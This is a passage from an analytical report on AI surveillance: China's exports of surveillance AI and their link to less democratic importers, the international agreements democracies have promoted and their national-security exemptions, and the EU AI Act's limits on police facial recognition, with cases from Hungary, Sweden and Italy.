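Here "trade" is 1 if the exporter sold that type of product to the importer and 0 otherwise. The controls include the size of both economies and the distance between them. β₁ measures whether China sells other advanced goods more widely than other exporters do, and β₂ measures whether those other exporters sell surveillance AI more widely than other advanced goods. β₃ is the additional effect when the exporter is China and the product is surveillance AI.

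β₁ was close to zero, so China was not an unusually widespread seller of other advanced goods for its size and location. β₂ was −0.356: for other exporters, a link in surveillance AI was about 36 percentage points less likely than a link in another advanced product. β₃ was 0.474, which more than cancels that out. For China, a link in surveillance AI was about 12 points more likely than a link in another product. No other country had as large an advantage.

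The surveillance figures come from announcements and the other figures from official trade statistics, so β₂ will be too low if announcements miss many sales. β₃ is more reliable because it compares exporters with one another, but it would be too high if Chinese companies announced a larger share of their sales than their competitors did. They may have, since Feldstein says Huawei has an incentive to highlight its abilities.

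The economists think that demand from China's own government helped create the advantage. They cite their earlier research, which found that Chinese companies became more likely to export after winning contracts with public security agencies. This is direct evidence from AI surveillance that police contracts at home can help a company sell abroad. But the Chinese contracts also gave companies access to large government datasets, so police contracts in London or Los Angeles may not have the same effect.

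### Do less democratic governments import more?

Beraja and colleagues divided the 100 largest economies into 48 strong democracies and 52 weak democracies and autocracies, using a rating called the Polity score. These are the average numbers of import deals per country:

| Source of the imports | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
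| China | 1.6 (about 9%) | 2.2 (about 26%) |
| United States | 2.4 (about 13%) | 0.8 (about 9%) |

Strong democracies imported more than twice as much surveillance AI as weak democracies and autocracies, yet the study concludes that the latter are "more likely to import surveillance AI". That conclusion is relative to other technologies. Weak democracies and autocracies tend to be poorer and import less advanced technology in general. After adjusting for the size of economies and for distance, the economists found that these countries were 3.8 percentage points less likely than strong democracies to have a trade link in other advanced goods, but only 0.5 points less likely to have one in surveillance AI. The 3.3-point difference is the extent to which their imports lean toward surveillance AI.

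A few heavy importers may also raise the average for strong democracies. The number of deals varied widely within this group, with a standard deviation of 32.3, well above the average.

The finding has since reached policymakers through the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), which states that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance technologies but omits the comparison to other goods. Readers who see only that statement could think that strong democracies buy less.

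China's exports of surveillance AI are skewed towards less democratic countries. The skew was 22 percentage points relative to China's other advanced exports, none of which were skewed this way. Chinese aid did not explain the difference, since countries that received more aid were no more likely to import the technology. The cheap loans that Feldstein described therefore seem less important overall, though they may still have mattered in particular countries.

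For American exports, the estimated lean was −1.5 points, with a standard error of 7.7. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the true lean could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 points towards strong democracies to 14 points away from them. The contrast with China is clearer. In a direct comparison, China's lean towards less democratic countries was 32 points greater than America's, with a standard error of about 10.

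The timing of American exports does not suggest that companies' own policies steered sales away from autocracies. Of the 23 American companies in the data, IBM, Microsoft and Google had announced bans on some of these sales, starting with Microsoft in 2018. The bans should have strengthened any lean towards strong democracies. The economists found a lean of 23 points using only deals made by 2017, but it disappears once later deals are added. The early sample contains fewer than half the deals, so the change may be partly noise.

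Companies could also hide embarrassing sales. Beraja and colleagues point out that firms do publicise deals with autocracies, citing an American company's press release about Kuwait. When they removed the United States from their comparisons of China with the rest of the world, the results barely changed, so missing American deals are unlikely to explain why China stands out. But this test does not measure how many American sales went unreported. If American companies mainly hid sales to autocracies, the true share of their exports going to autocracies would be higher than the estimate suggests.

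### Purchases in years of unrest

The study's third finding is that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to make surveillance AI deals with China in years when political unrest was higher. Beraja and colleagues measured unrest with GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest raised the chance of a deal in the same year by about 7 percentage points, or by 9 to 10 points after adjustments for national trends, trade and income. These estimates are either just below or at about the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

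Imports of Chinese surveillance AI had not been rising before the unrest, which supports the view that unrest led to the purchases. Strong democracies showed no such rise in imports after unrest. Chinese arms sales also rose after unrest, but China's other advanced exports did not. The estimates for American surveillance AI were also positive, but too imprecise to distinguish a large effect from none.

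Unrest and camera purchases might also rise in the same year because a government has decided on a crackdown. The study's measure of unrest includes coercion and violence as well as protests, and one of its sample headlines is about police in Laos arresting activists, so arrests made during the crackdown could count as unrest.

Among less democratic countries, those that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest saw the quality of their elections decline more between the mid-2000s and about 2020. The economists who found this pattern think a government trying to tighten control may both import the technology and weaken elections, and they do not argue that the imports caused the decline. Imports from the United States were similarly associated with declining election quality, although that estimate was less certain.

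They also found that one of the 21 countries that imported more than the median amount during unrest became an established democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. With only six transitions, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Did democracies' example persuade anyone?

Neither Feldstein nor Beraja and colleagues tested whether democracies' use of AI surveillance causes other governments to adopt it. Feldstein's index shows that many democracies and non-democracies have it, but not which adopted it first. Beraja and colleagues' trade study has dates, but they used them to examine unrest in the importing country and did not include what police in other countries were doing at the time.

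A researcher could record when police in each democracy began using facial recognition, and then check whether governments with close ties to that country bought similar systems sooner than comparable governments without such ties. The researcher should count purchases from any supplier, since a government impressed by London's cameras might still buy from Huawei. The researcher would also need to distinguish imitation from rivalry. Feldstein cites the scholar Akın Ünver, who argues that when China supplies cheap surveillance technology to one country, that country's rivals may buy from the same companies to keep up.

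Sellers seem to think that having democratic customers helps them attract other buyers. In 2017 Huawei gave the French town of Valenciennes a surveillance system to demonstrate its safe-city model, and Feldstein was struck by how many case studies on the company's website came from Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain.

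## Which international rules have democracies promoted, and what do they exempt?

Since 2021 democracies have supported four main agreements on how governments should use AI, and none clearly bans police from scanning crowds for wanted people's faces. Three are voluntary, and the fourth, a Council of Europe treaty, will bind its parties but had not entered into force by late 2026. The treaty exempts national security because EU governments insisted on the exemption, despite American objections.

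### Promises at the United Nations

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 23 November 2021. Its statement on surveillance is the broadest in any of the four agreements: AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". All 193 member states accepted this, including China. The United States took no part because it had left UNESCO in 2018 and did not rejoin until 2023.

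The sentence was easy to accept because the recommendation is voluntary and doesn't define "mass surveillance". A government can endorse it and still deny that its own cameras are used for mass surveillance. When China adopted the recommendation, its police were already combining camera footage, checkpoint scans and bank records in Xinjiang. British police could also deny that they conduct mass surveillance, and they would have a better case because they delete the biometric data of people who trigger no alert.

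The United States proposed the UN General Assembly's first general resolution on AI, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. More than 120 states, again including China, co-sponsored it. Under it, states should stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. The resolution is not binding and does not mention facial recognition or crime forecasting. It covers only AI "in the non-military domain" and does not specify whether this excludes intelligence agencies, some of which, like the US National Security Agency, are part of a defence ministry.

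American police had used facial recognition for years by then, and the United States still gathered support for the text. But the text required so little of other governments that they had few reasons to reject it, so its adoption is weak evidence that police use at home doesn't hurt a country's ability to win support abroad.

### The Guiding Principles of 2023

The Freedom Online Coalition deals with surveillance more directly. It has grown from about 15 governments in 2011 to more than 40, according to Konstantinos Komaitis's *Trump Ends America's Leadership on Internet Freedom* (2026). The United States helped build it and chaired it in 2023 (Linzer and Bhatia, *The U.S. Heel Turn on International Cooperation*, 2026). In March 2023, its 36 members at the time agreed on the *Guiding Principles on Government Use of Surveillance Technologies*. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law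 (ICNL, 2023) lists eight more governments that joined them, including Albania, Ecuador and Kosovo.

These principles are voluntary and apply to only three kinds of conduct. The first is using internet controls to suppress rights. The second is combining video surveillance with AI to "persistently identify and monitor people without an appropriate legal basis". The third is using big data tools to support discriminatory law enforcement and to target dissidents, journalists or vulnerable groups as a means of social and political control. Governments may apply the principles to other activities but are not asked to.

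A police force with a camera van can fairly argue that it has a legal basis and does not monitor anyone persistently. Specialists dispute whether general police powers are an "appropriate" basis, and the coalition did not define the word. Predictive policing may also be exempt. The algorithm that Lum and Isaac ran on Oakland's records would have sent police disproportionately to black residents without anyone having to intend political control.

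Even within the three areas, the coalition made most of the rights test optional. Governments "may incorporate principles such as lawfulness, necessity, proportionality, or reasonableness". They should use facial recognition only when it is "lawful and appropriate in the circumstances", a much looser standard than the European Data Protection Board's "indispensable". They should be open about the legal basis for surveillance, but may withhold information that would harm law enforcement or national security. The text has no national-security exemption as such, but these qualifications largely serve the same purpose.

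The Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement Presented at the 54th Session* (2023) called for responsible use of surveillance technologies. Michèle Taylor, the US ambassador to the UN Human Rights Council, delivered it in October 2023 on behalf of 59 countries. Support had grown since March. The soft wording made it harder to show that any of these governments was inconsistent, because they had made few promises that their own police could break.

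### The Council of Europe treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI, for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). Eleven non-members joined the negotiations, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, and the European Commission negotiated for the EU. China, India and Russia did not take part.

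In the preamble, the signatories oppose the use of AI for repression, including through "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance". Parties must assess and document the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, give affected people enough information to contest decisions, let them complain to an authority, and set up independent oversight. No article deals specifically with facial recognition or predictive policing. The treaty creates no new human rights. According to its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), it aims to apply existing rights to AI.

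Negotiators weakened several provisions late in the process. The Council of Europe (2023) published a draft on 18 December 2023, before the final round of talks. Much of its language was in square brackets because governments had not yet agreed on it.

| Subject | Draft of December 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Repressive surveillance | In one option, signatories condemned its "documented and ongoing" use by "some States" | Signatories oppose such use, without any reference to what particular states are doing |
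| Bans | Parties must set up mechanisms to ban or suspend uses incompatible with human rights | Parties must assess whether a ban or suspension is needed |
| National security | Three of four options exempted only "essential" interests | The exemption covers all national security interests |
| Whistleblowers | Parties must protect them | No such article |

### What the national-security exemption removes

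Article 3 of the treaty lets a party exempt activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". It also excludes matters of national defence entirely, along with most research on systems not yet in use.

Suppose a police force and an intelligence agency use the same facial recognition software, the police to find burglars and the agency to follow suspected foreign spies. The police must comply with the treaty. According to its explanatory report, the treaty covers ordinary law enforcement, including work against threats to public security, as long as national security is not at stake. The government can exempt the intelligence agency from the treaty's duties to assess risks, document its systems and accept complaints. The agency must still obey other human rights treaties, such as the European Convention on Human Rights, and its surveillance must still pass the three-part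 test. But the exemption would deprive people under surveillance of procedures that might have helped them discover and prove a violation of their rights.

*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, calls this a "blanket exemption", which slightly overstates it. The article quotes the clause as covering "national interests", which would include almost anything a government cares about, but the treaty's exemption is limited to "national security interests". Still, the treaty does not define these interests, so a government that regards protesters as a security threat could claim the exemption for its surveillance of them. The reassurance about ordinary policing appears in a report that is expressly not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

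The clause's safeguard also became softer. Three of the four December options let a government use the exemption only "if" its activities complied with international law. The final text grants the exemption "with the understanding that" they comply, which makes it less clear what happens when they don't.

Campaigners had objected to the exemption throughout. The open letter in ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs* urged governments to reject blanket exemptions for security and defence. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty, but Concerns Remain* reports that the Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, proposed limiting states' ability to restrict the treaty on security grounds.

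### Which governments asked for the exemptions?

The drafts alone do not show which governments wanted what, because the December text does not identify the government behind each option. Governments also kept civil society and companies out of the drafting group. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* cites a report by the news outlet Euractiv that the United States requested the exclusion to keep countries' positions from becoming public. Officials told Wade Hoxtell of the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank, that the reason was that positions had been leaking and governments wanted to speak candidly. The fullest account of governments' positions comes from the interviews in Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025).

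EU member states pushed for the national security exemption. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded military uses but did not explicitly exempt national security. Member states objected, citing the EU treaty provision that makes national security the sole responsibility of each member. They won a broader exemption in the Act and then gave the Commission no mandate to include national security in the Council of Europe treaty.

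American officials argued against exempting national security from the treaty. According to Hoxtell, they reasoned that because any government could eventually join, an exemption would let countries such as China sign without accepting limits on their security agencies. The Americans gave way when the EU and other governments insisted on the exemption. This account of their reasoning relies on only two interviews, and American officials may have found it easier to argue for a limit that they expected Europe to refuse.

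The two sides swapped roles over private companies. The first draft covered only AI systems that the public sector operated. Statewatch published governments' comments on that draft from September 2022, and notes that several delegations wanted companies included but Britain did not ask for this. The EU later argued that the treaty should cover companies by default and let governments opt out. The United States, supported by Britain, Canada and Japan, wanted to leave companies out unless a government opted in. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* also names Israel as a supporter of the US position.

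The final text is closer to the American position. Each party must address the risks that companies create, but it may do so either by applying the treaty's principles to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary. The Commission won a requirement that each party declare its choice. Norway chose to apply the principles in full, while Ukraine chose other measures.

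The treaty covers a contractor that runs facial recognition for the police, since the company is acting on a public authority's behalf. Governments can regulate companies' other work less strictly, including the development of surveillance systems for sale abroad. Even the EU, which applies the treaty's principles to companies through the AI Act, limited its declaration to systems sold, made available or used in the EU.

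### Were democracies protecting their own surveillance?

The treaty's national security exemption was partly meant to protect governments' own use of AI surveillance. EU governments wanted to keep control of their intelligence services, and the exemption allows those services to use AI surveillance without following the treaty's procedures. But the governments also had a longstanding legal reason to keep the EU out of all security matters, and they would probably have raised it even if their agencies had no facial recognition.

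The link to policing is weaker still. The exemption leaves ordinary law enforcement inside the treaty, so it would have been a poor way for interior ministries to protect police cameras. Hoxtell also does not describe a police ministry objecting to a particular draft. More likely, the treaty's duties towards police are vague because governments wanted many signatures. Germany, France, Spain and several other EU members put broad participation ahead of strict wording, which they could do because the AI Act would bind them anyway.

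The United States also resisted covering companies for a reason unrelated to surveillance. Congress had passed no general law on AI, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies, so his negotiators could not promise to regulate the private sector. Commercial interests may also have had some influence. Meta, Microsoft and IBM took part in the talks, and the last two have sold surveillance AI abroad. But Hoxtell found that companies said little because they realised early on that the treaty would not cause them problems. Their participation is therefore weak evidence that surveillance exporters get rules weakened.

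The Guiding Principles are harder to judge. Their final wording suits governments that already use facial recognition, but readers cannot tell from it who asked for "may incorporate" or why. The 36 governments worked by consensus, so a single reluctant member could have been responsible for the phrase.

Democracies wrote a security exemption into the one binding treaty, and every government that joins will be able to use it. The American negotiators' warning about China applies equally to a country that becomes less democratic after ratifying. To that extent the treaty supports the theory that democracies weaken rules while drafting them, although it does not show that their police cameras were the reason.

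### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

By 23 October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Fifteen were Council of Europe members, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The others were the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Six of the eleven non-members that took part in the negotiations, including Australia and Mexico, had not signed.

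Only the EU had ratified the Council of Europe's AI treaty, on 15 May 2026. The treaty takes effect just over three months after its fifth ratification, provided at least three of the five are from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The treaty therefore cannot take effect before February 2027, and will take longer if other governments continue at this pace.

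Neither Britain nor the United States has ratified the treaty, so British police and American intelligence agencies cannot yet violate it. Critics can still accuse both governments of insincerity for ignoring principles they signed.

### The American retreat

The United States, one of the treaty's two most influential negotiators, has since lost interest in this kind of rule. Hoxtell considers US ratification highly unlikely under President Trump, who also rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. In July 2025 the administration announced that it would leave UNESCO again at the end of 2026.

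On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the US to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the Freedom Online Coalition, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the International Cotton Advisory Committee. In *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register, he wrote that after a review by the secretary of state he had found membership of all of them "contrary to the interests of the United States". He gave no reason specific to the coalition, and did not mention surveillance, policing or charges of hypocrisy.

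On 10 February, the United States formally notified Switzerland, the chair of the Freedom Online Coalition, of its withdrawal. In its announcement, the coalition expressed regret and left open the possibility of a return (Freedom Online Coalition, 2026).

Isabel Linzer and Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group, replied that the decision would harm US interests as well as human rights. They expect allies to pursue their goals with less regard for Washington, and authoritarian governments to gain influence in international bodies. Their main example is the UN Cybercrime Convention, which Russia first proposed in 2017 and the UN adopted in December 2024. They consider the final text disappointing but better than Russia's original plan, partly because campaigners had used the coalition to press the United States to fight for stronger human rights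 protections.

Komaitis, an internet policy specialist, similarly argues that China will have more room to redefine terms such as "internet freedom". He is less pessimistic about the coalition itself, which has its own staff and a varied membership. He suggests that it could become more international without the United States, though its statements may carry less weight for a while. He and the other critics wrote within ten days of Trump's order, so their claims about its effects are predictions.

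### Why a later loss of influence will be hard to explain

If fewer governments support American proposals on surveillance after 2026, there will be simpler explanations than police use of facial recognition at home, which critics may blame. The United States has left the group through which it used to gather support, and it may not make any proposals. It has also cut funding for human rights programmes abroad and revoked the visas of several Europeans who worked on rules for online platforms. In January 2026 its forces seized Venezuela's president without multilateral authorisation. Any of these actions could make other governments less willing to follow the United States.

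American police used facial recognition both before and after the withdrawal, so this alone cannot explain a decline that starts in 2026. It might still have contributed if foreign governments had only recently learned of it, or if their resentment had built up over time. Showing that would require evidence from before the withdrawal, ideally from governments that refused an American proposal on surveillance, citing police practice.

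The coalition could provide a modest test of whether American double standards deterred other governments. If they did, some of those governments should become more willing to join it or endorse its statements now that the United States has left. Britain may provide a better test, since it signed the treaty while its police were expanding live facial recognition. Researchers could compare how undecided states respond to British proposals and to similar proposals from a country whose police rarely use the technology.

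## What does the EU AI Act forbid police to do?

The EU's AI Act bans police from scanning faces in public places in real time, unless they are looking for specific people for one of a few serious reasons. It also restricts crime prediction and the collection of face images. These bans took effect on 2 February 2025. Weaker rules for searching recorded footage apply from December 2027. The Act does not cover systems used only for national security.

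### Crime prediction and face databases

Article 5 of the Act lists the banned practices. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. One clause bans software that assesses someone's risk of committing a crime "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on their personality traits. Profiling means using software to evaluate people from their personal data. Police may use software to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.

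Because of the word "solely", a European version of Chicago's heat list would be illegal if it scored people only from their profiles, but it might be legal if police also had other evidence, such as a witness who linked the person to a shooting. The article does not specify how much other evidence is enough.

The clause also covers only forecasts about people. PredPol's algorithm ranks places, so this ban would not stop a European police force from running it on drug arrest data, despite the racial bias shown in the Oakland simulation.

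Another clause bans anyone from building or expanding a facial recognition database through "untargeted scraping" of images from the internet or security cameras. The American company Clearview AI built its face search engine by scraping the web in this way. Police can keep their databases of custody photographs, and because the ban covers only untargeted scraping, it does not stop them from collecting pictures of a particular suspect.

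Two other bans largely do not apply to the police. The ban on software that infers emotions applies only in workplaces and schools. The ban on using biometric data to infer someone's race, politics or sexual orientation exempts the categorising of biometric data in law enforcement.

### When police may use live facial recognition

Police may use live facial recognition in publicly accessible places only when it is "strictly necessary" for one of these purposes:

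- finding missing people, or particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a person suspected of one of 16 types of serious offence, such as murder, rape or drug trafficking, if the maximum sentence is at least four years in prison

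Even for these purposes, police cannot legally use live recognition until their country passes a law that allows it. The law can allow fewer purposes than the Act does, and the government must send the rules to the European Commission within 30 days of the law's passage.

Before using a system, police must assess its effects on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. They also need permission for each use from a court or an independent authority whose decisions are binding. The permission must limit the time, the place and the people sought. In an emergency, police can start without permission, but they must apply for it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. No authority may make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone solely because the software found a match.

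Police must report each use to the national data protection authority and to the regulator that supervises AI products. These bodies send annual reports to the Commission, which publishes combined figures. The figures should show how often courts refused permission but will leave out sensitive operational details, so outsiders may not be able to judge whether a particular use was justified.

### A missing child and a banned march

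Suppose a nine-year-old disappears at a railway station, and police in another city want to know who is attending a banned march. The penalty for attending is a fine.

| Test | Missing child | People at the march |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding a missing person qualifies | Attending is not one of the 16 offences and carries no prison sentence |
| National law | Must allow live recognition for missing people | Cannot allow it for this purpose |
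| Permission | A court can approve a search for one face, at this station, for a few hours | A court must refuse |
| Emergency | Police can start now and apply within 24 hours | Urgency makes no difference without a lawful purpose |

The lawful search still compares the face of everyone at the station with the child's. The court has to decide whether finding the child justifies scanning everyone's face, the same proportionality question that divides people over the Western Australian trial.

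If police had good evidence that a particular terrorist planned to attack the march, a court could let them scan the crowd for that suspect, but they could not use the scan to list who attended. If they instead filmed the march and searched the recording a week later, the ban on live recognition would not apply.

Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, police cannot use live recognition to identify a shoplifter or deploy it in a broad, untargeted way, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*.

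### Weaker rules for recorded footage

Article 26 of the Act regulates retrospective facial recognition as a "high-risk" use but does not ban it. Police searching footage for a particular suspect need permission from a court or an administrative authority, but they can request it up to 48 hours after starting. They need no permission for a first attempt to identify an unknown suspect if they have objective facts linking that person to the offence. The search must relate to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person, but the crime need not be serious. Police could therefore use facial recognition on recorded footage to identify a shoplifter, although they may not use it live for that purpose.

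Even these rules are not yet in force. The Commission proposed amendments to simplify the Act in November 2025, and they took effect on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, they postponed the duties for high-risk systems in biometrics and law enforcement to 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned. Until then, police who search recorded footage must follow data protection and human rights law but not the Act's permission rule.

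Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the amendments left the existing prohibitions, including those on police, in place. The amendments add bans on software that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. They also let developers use sensitive personal data, such as data about race, to detect and correct bias, subject to strict safeguards. This could help police test their systems.

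### Who is outside the Act?

The Act does not cover AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whichever organisation uses them. An intelligence agency, or a police force acting only for national security, can therefore scan a crowd without following Article 5. If the police also use the system against ordinary crime, the Act applies at least to that use. As with the Council of Europe treaty, the reach of this exemption depends largely on what a government chooses to call national security.

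The police bans do not bind every EU country equally. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the bans on live recognition and individual crime prediction rest on the EU's powers over data protection. Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs from EU law on policing and justice, so these bans do not bind Denmark and bind Ireland only in part.

### How the exceptions survived the negotiations

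The exceptions for live recognition were in the Commission's first proposal, in April 2021. The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, published a presentation on the proposal that called the bans "deliberately narrow". The proposal would have let police use live recognition to look for suspects in 32 categories of crime, if the crime carried a maximum sentence of at least three years.

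In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a much stricter text that completely banned live recognition in public places. It also added bans on scraping faces and on predicting crime from profiles, and left the word "solely" out of the prediction ban. *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (Magenta, 2026) reports that several national governments wanted more freedom for their police, but does not name them. Later live recognition laws are only weak evidence of which governments these were, since a government may use a power it never asked for.

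Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. The Parliament gave up its complete ban, but the list of offences fell from 32 categories to 16 and the minimum penalty rose to four years. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that the final Act bans more practices than the Commission first proposed.

This history partly supports the theory that democracies weaken rules while drafting them. The exceptions for live recognition existed before the negotiations, which narrowed them. But the ban on crime prediction ended up weaker than the Parliament's version, and member states won a broader national security exemption than the Commission had proposed.

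### Hungary's threat to Pride marchers

In March 2025, six weeks after the new rules took effect, Hungary's parliament banned Pride events and challenged the rules by allowing police to identify participants with facial recognition. eucrim's *Hungary* reports that people who attended a banned protest risked fines of up to €500, and that police could use the technology against anyone suspected of a petty offence.

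Whether this broke the AI Act depends on whether the recognition was live. *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary*, from the digital rights network EDRi, argues that it was, because police could film people, identify them automatically and investigate them on the spot. On that reading, the Hungarian law was plainly illegal, since attending a march is not a serious crime. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, also thought the plan would breach it, according to Zsiros (2025), *Hungary's Gay Pride surveillance would breach the EU's AI Act*. If the police identified people from recordings afterwards, Article 5 would not apply, and opponents would have to rely on other laws, such as those protecting personal data and peaceful assembly.

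The law drew strong criticism within the EU. Seventeen EU countries asked Hungary to revise its measures (Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ+ surveillance*), and a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would not hesitate to act (heise online's *Pride parades*). But at the end of September 2025, campaigners were still urging the Commission to start infringement proceedings, the procedure for taking a member state to court (ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025)).

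A new Hungarian government took office in May 2026. In October, parliament voted to remove the anti-LGBTQ provisions from the country's "child protection" law (Lavers 2026, *Hungarian lawmakers approve bill to remove anti-LGBTQ provisions from 'child protection' law*). Human rights advocates welcomed the vote but still saw important gaps (Bayer 2026, *Kurswechsel in Ungarn*). The police's power to use facial recognition is in a separate law, so the vote alone does not show that police have lost it.

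### Sweden and Italy legalise live recognition

Sweden's law on police use of real-time facial recognition took effect on 1 July 2026. According to the Swedish parliament's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*, police can use it to find certain victims and missing people, prevent serious violence, and look for people suspected or convicted of serious crimes. As under the Act, they can start without a permit in urgent cases if they apply for one within 24 hours.

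Gang violence had made policing a pressing issue in Sweden, where gang shootings had killed 23 bystanders in three years (Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition*). MLex's *Sweden's privacy watchdog to see budget increase for AI Act duties* (2026) reports that the government also proposed an additional SEK 1 million, roughly €100,000, for the data protection authority's new duties under the Act, which include overseeing police AI. That would pay for perhaps one or two more staff.

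Italy's government initially wanted to go further, with a draft decree that would have let police collect biometric data from everyone passing through sensitive places, such as squares and stadiums, and keep it for seven days in case someone committed a crime. The government argued that police would only be collecting data at that stage, and that recognition would come later. The data protection authority feared mass surveillance. In July 2026 a Commission spokesperson pointed out that the Act bans live identification in public places, with narrow exceptions.

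The cabinet changed the decree before approving it on 4 August. Police can still keep video for seven days, but they cannot process it biometrically until after a crime, according to *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (Vinciguerra, 2026). They can then use it only to confirm an existing suspect's identity, not to search large collections of images for an unknown suspect. This is stricter than the Act's rule for recorded footage.

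The Italian case is the best evidence so far that the Act limits police powers, because the government dropped a surveillance plan after a warning from Brussels. But the government was also under pressure from opposition parties, which had protested outside the prime minister's office, and from disagreement among the governing parties.

An Italian decree now lets police use live facial recognition for up to 15 days at a time, with one possible 15-day extension. The version approved in August requires police to delete data collected without permission, except data obtained lawfully "on another legal basis". Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* points out that this version does not explain which cases the exception covers. The decree took effect on 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale*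 (2026).

Both countries also let prosecutors approve some uses, although the Act requires approval from a judicial or independent authority. In a 2021 case about phone records in Estonia, the EU's Court of Justice held that prosecutors who direct an investigation are not independent enough to approve police access to such data. Defendants could raise the same objection to a prosecutor's permit for live recognition.

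### Enforcement has relied on older laws

In France, much still depends on data protection law. A 2023 law for the Paris Olympics let the authorities use software to detect events such as crowd surges, but not to recognise faces. In December 2024 the French privacy regulator, CNIL, reported on police use of video-analysis software whose supplier also offers facial recognition. It concluded that the interior ministry had not used real-time facial recognition in public places, but issued six formal notices over breaches by municipal police. Biometric Update's *EU ban on high risk AI comes into force* adds that a court in Grenoble was stricter, ruling that the software processed personal data disproportionately. CNIL's notices show that French regulators will act against police, but they predate the AI Act's bans and so are not evidence that the Act has changed anything.

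The Act's penalties for police may also be weak. Companies that use a banned system can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides to what extent it will fine its own public authorities.

### Does the Act restrain surveillance or legitimise it?

The AI Act is much stricter on live facial recognition than any international agreement that democracies have promoted since 2021. It is binding, bans the practice by default, and requires permission for each use.

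Critics can reply that a ban with exceptions amounts to instructions for lawful use. The Swedish and Italian laws closely follow the Act's list of permitted purposes, and ministers can defend them as European standards. Police in both countries now have an explicit legal basis for scanning crowds, which will make the practice harder to challenge in court.

This objection is strongest if Sweden and Italy would not have legalised live recognition without the Act, which seems doubtful. Sweden had its own reason to do so, which was gang violence, and Italy's first draft suggests that its government would have chosen broader powers if it could. The Act probably narrowed both laws, though a comparison of two countries cannot prove it.

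The critics have a better case on retrospective searches and place-based forecasting. Police can do a great deal of both while complying with the Act, and people who have heard that Europe banned facial recognition may not realise how much remains legal. The difference between live and retrospective recognition can also be small for someone considering a protest, who may be just as reluctant to attend if police will identify the crowd a week later.

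The exceptions make it harder to accuse the EU of hypocrisy, because a member state that uses live facial recognition to find a kidnapped child is following the same rule that the EU recommends to others. Hungary's law is more damaging, because a foreign government can point out that a member state threatened peaceful marchers with facial recognition and that campaigners were still asking the Commission to take Hungary to court six months later. The Act's text and enforcement record don't show whether any government has rejected European rules for that reason.

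## Does police use in Britain and the United States meet the standards their governments promoted?

In 2026 the High Court accepted London's rules for live facial recognition, but no court has decided whether British police need to scan crowds on the current scale. Police kept using a national search tool after learning it was biased. In the United States, the rules vary by city and state, and federal immigration agents have scanned faces in the street with few outside checks.

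Britain and the United States had promised other countries little. Both backed the loosely worded Guiding Principles of 2023 and signed the Council of Europe treaty, which is not yet in force. Their police can therefore fail the full test of legality, necessity and proportionality without violating either document.

### Edward Bridges and the first British ruling

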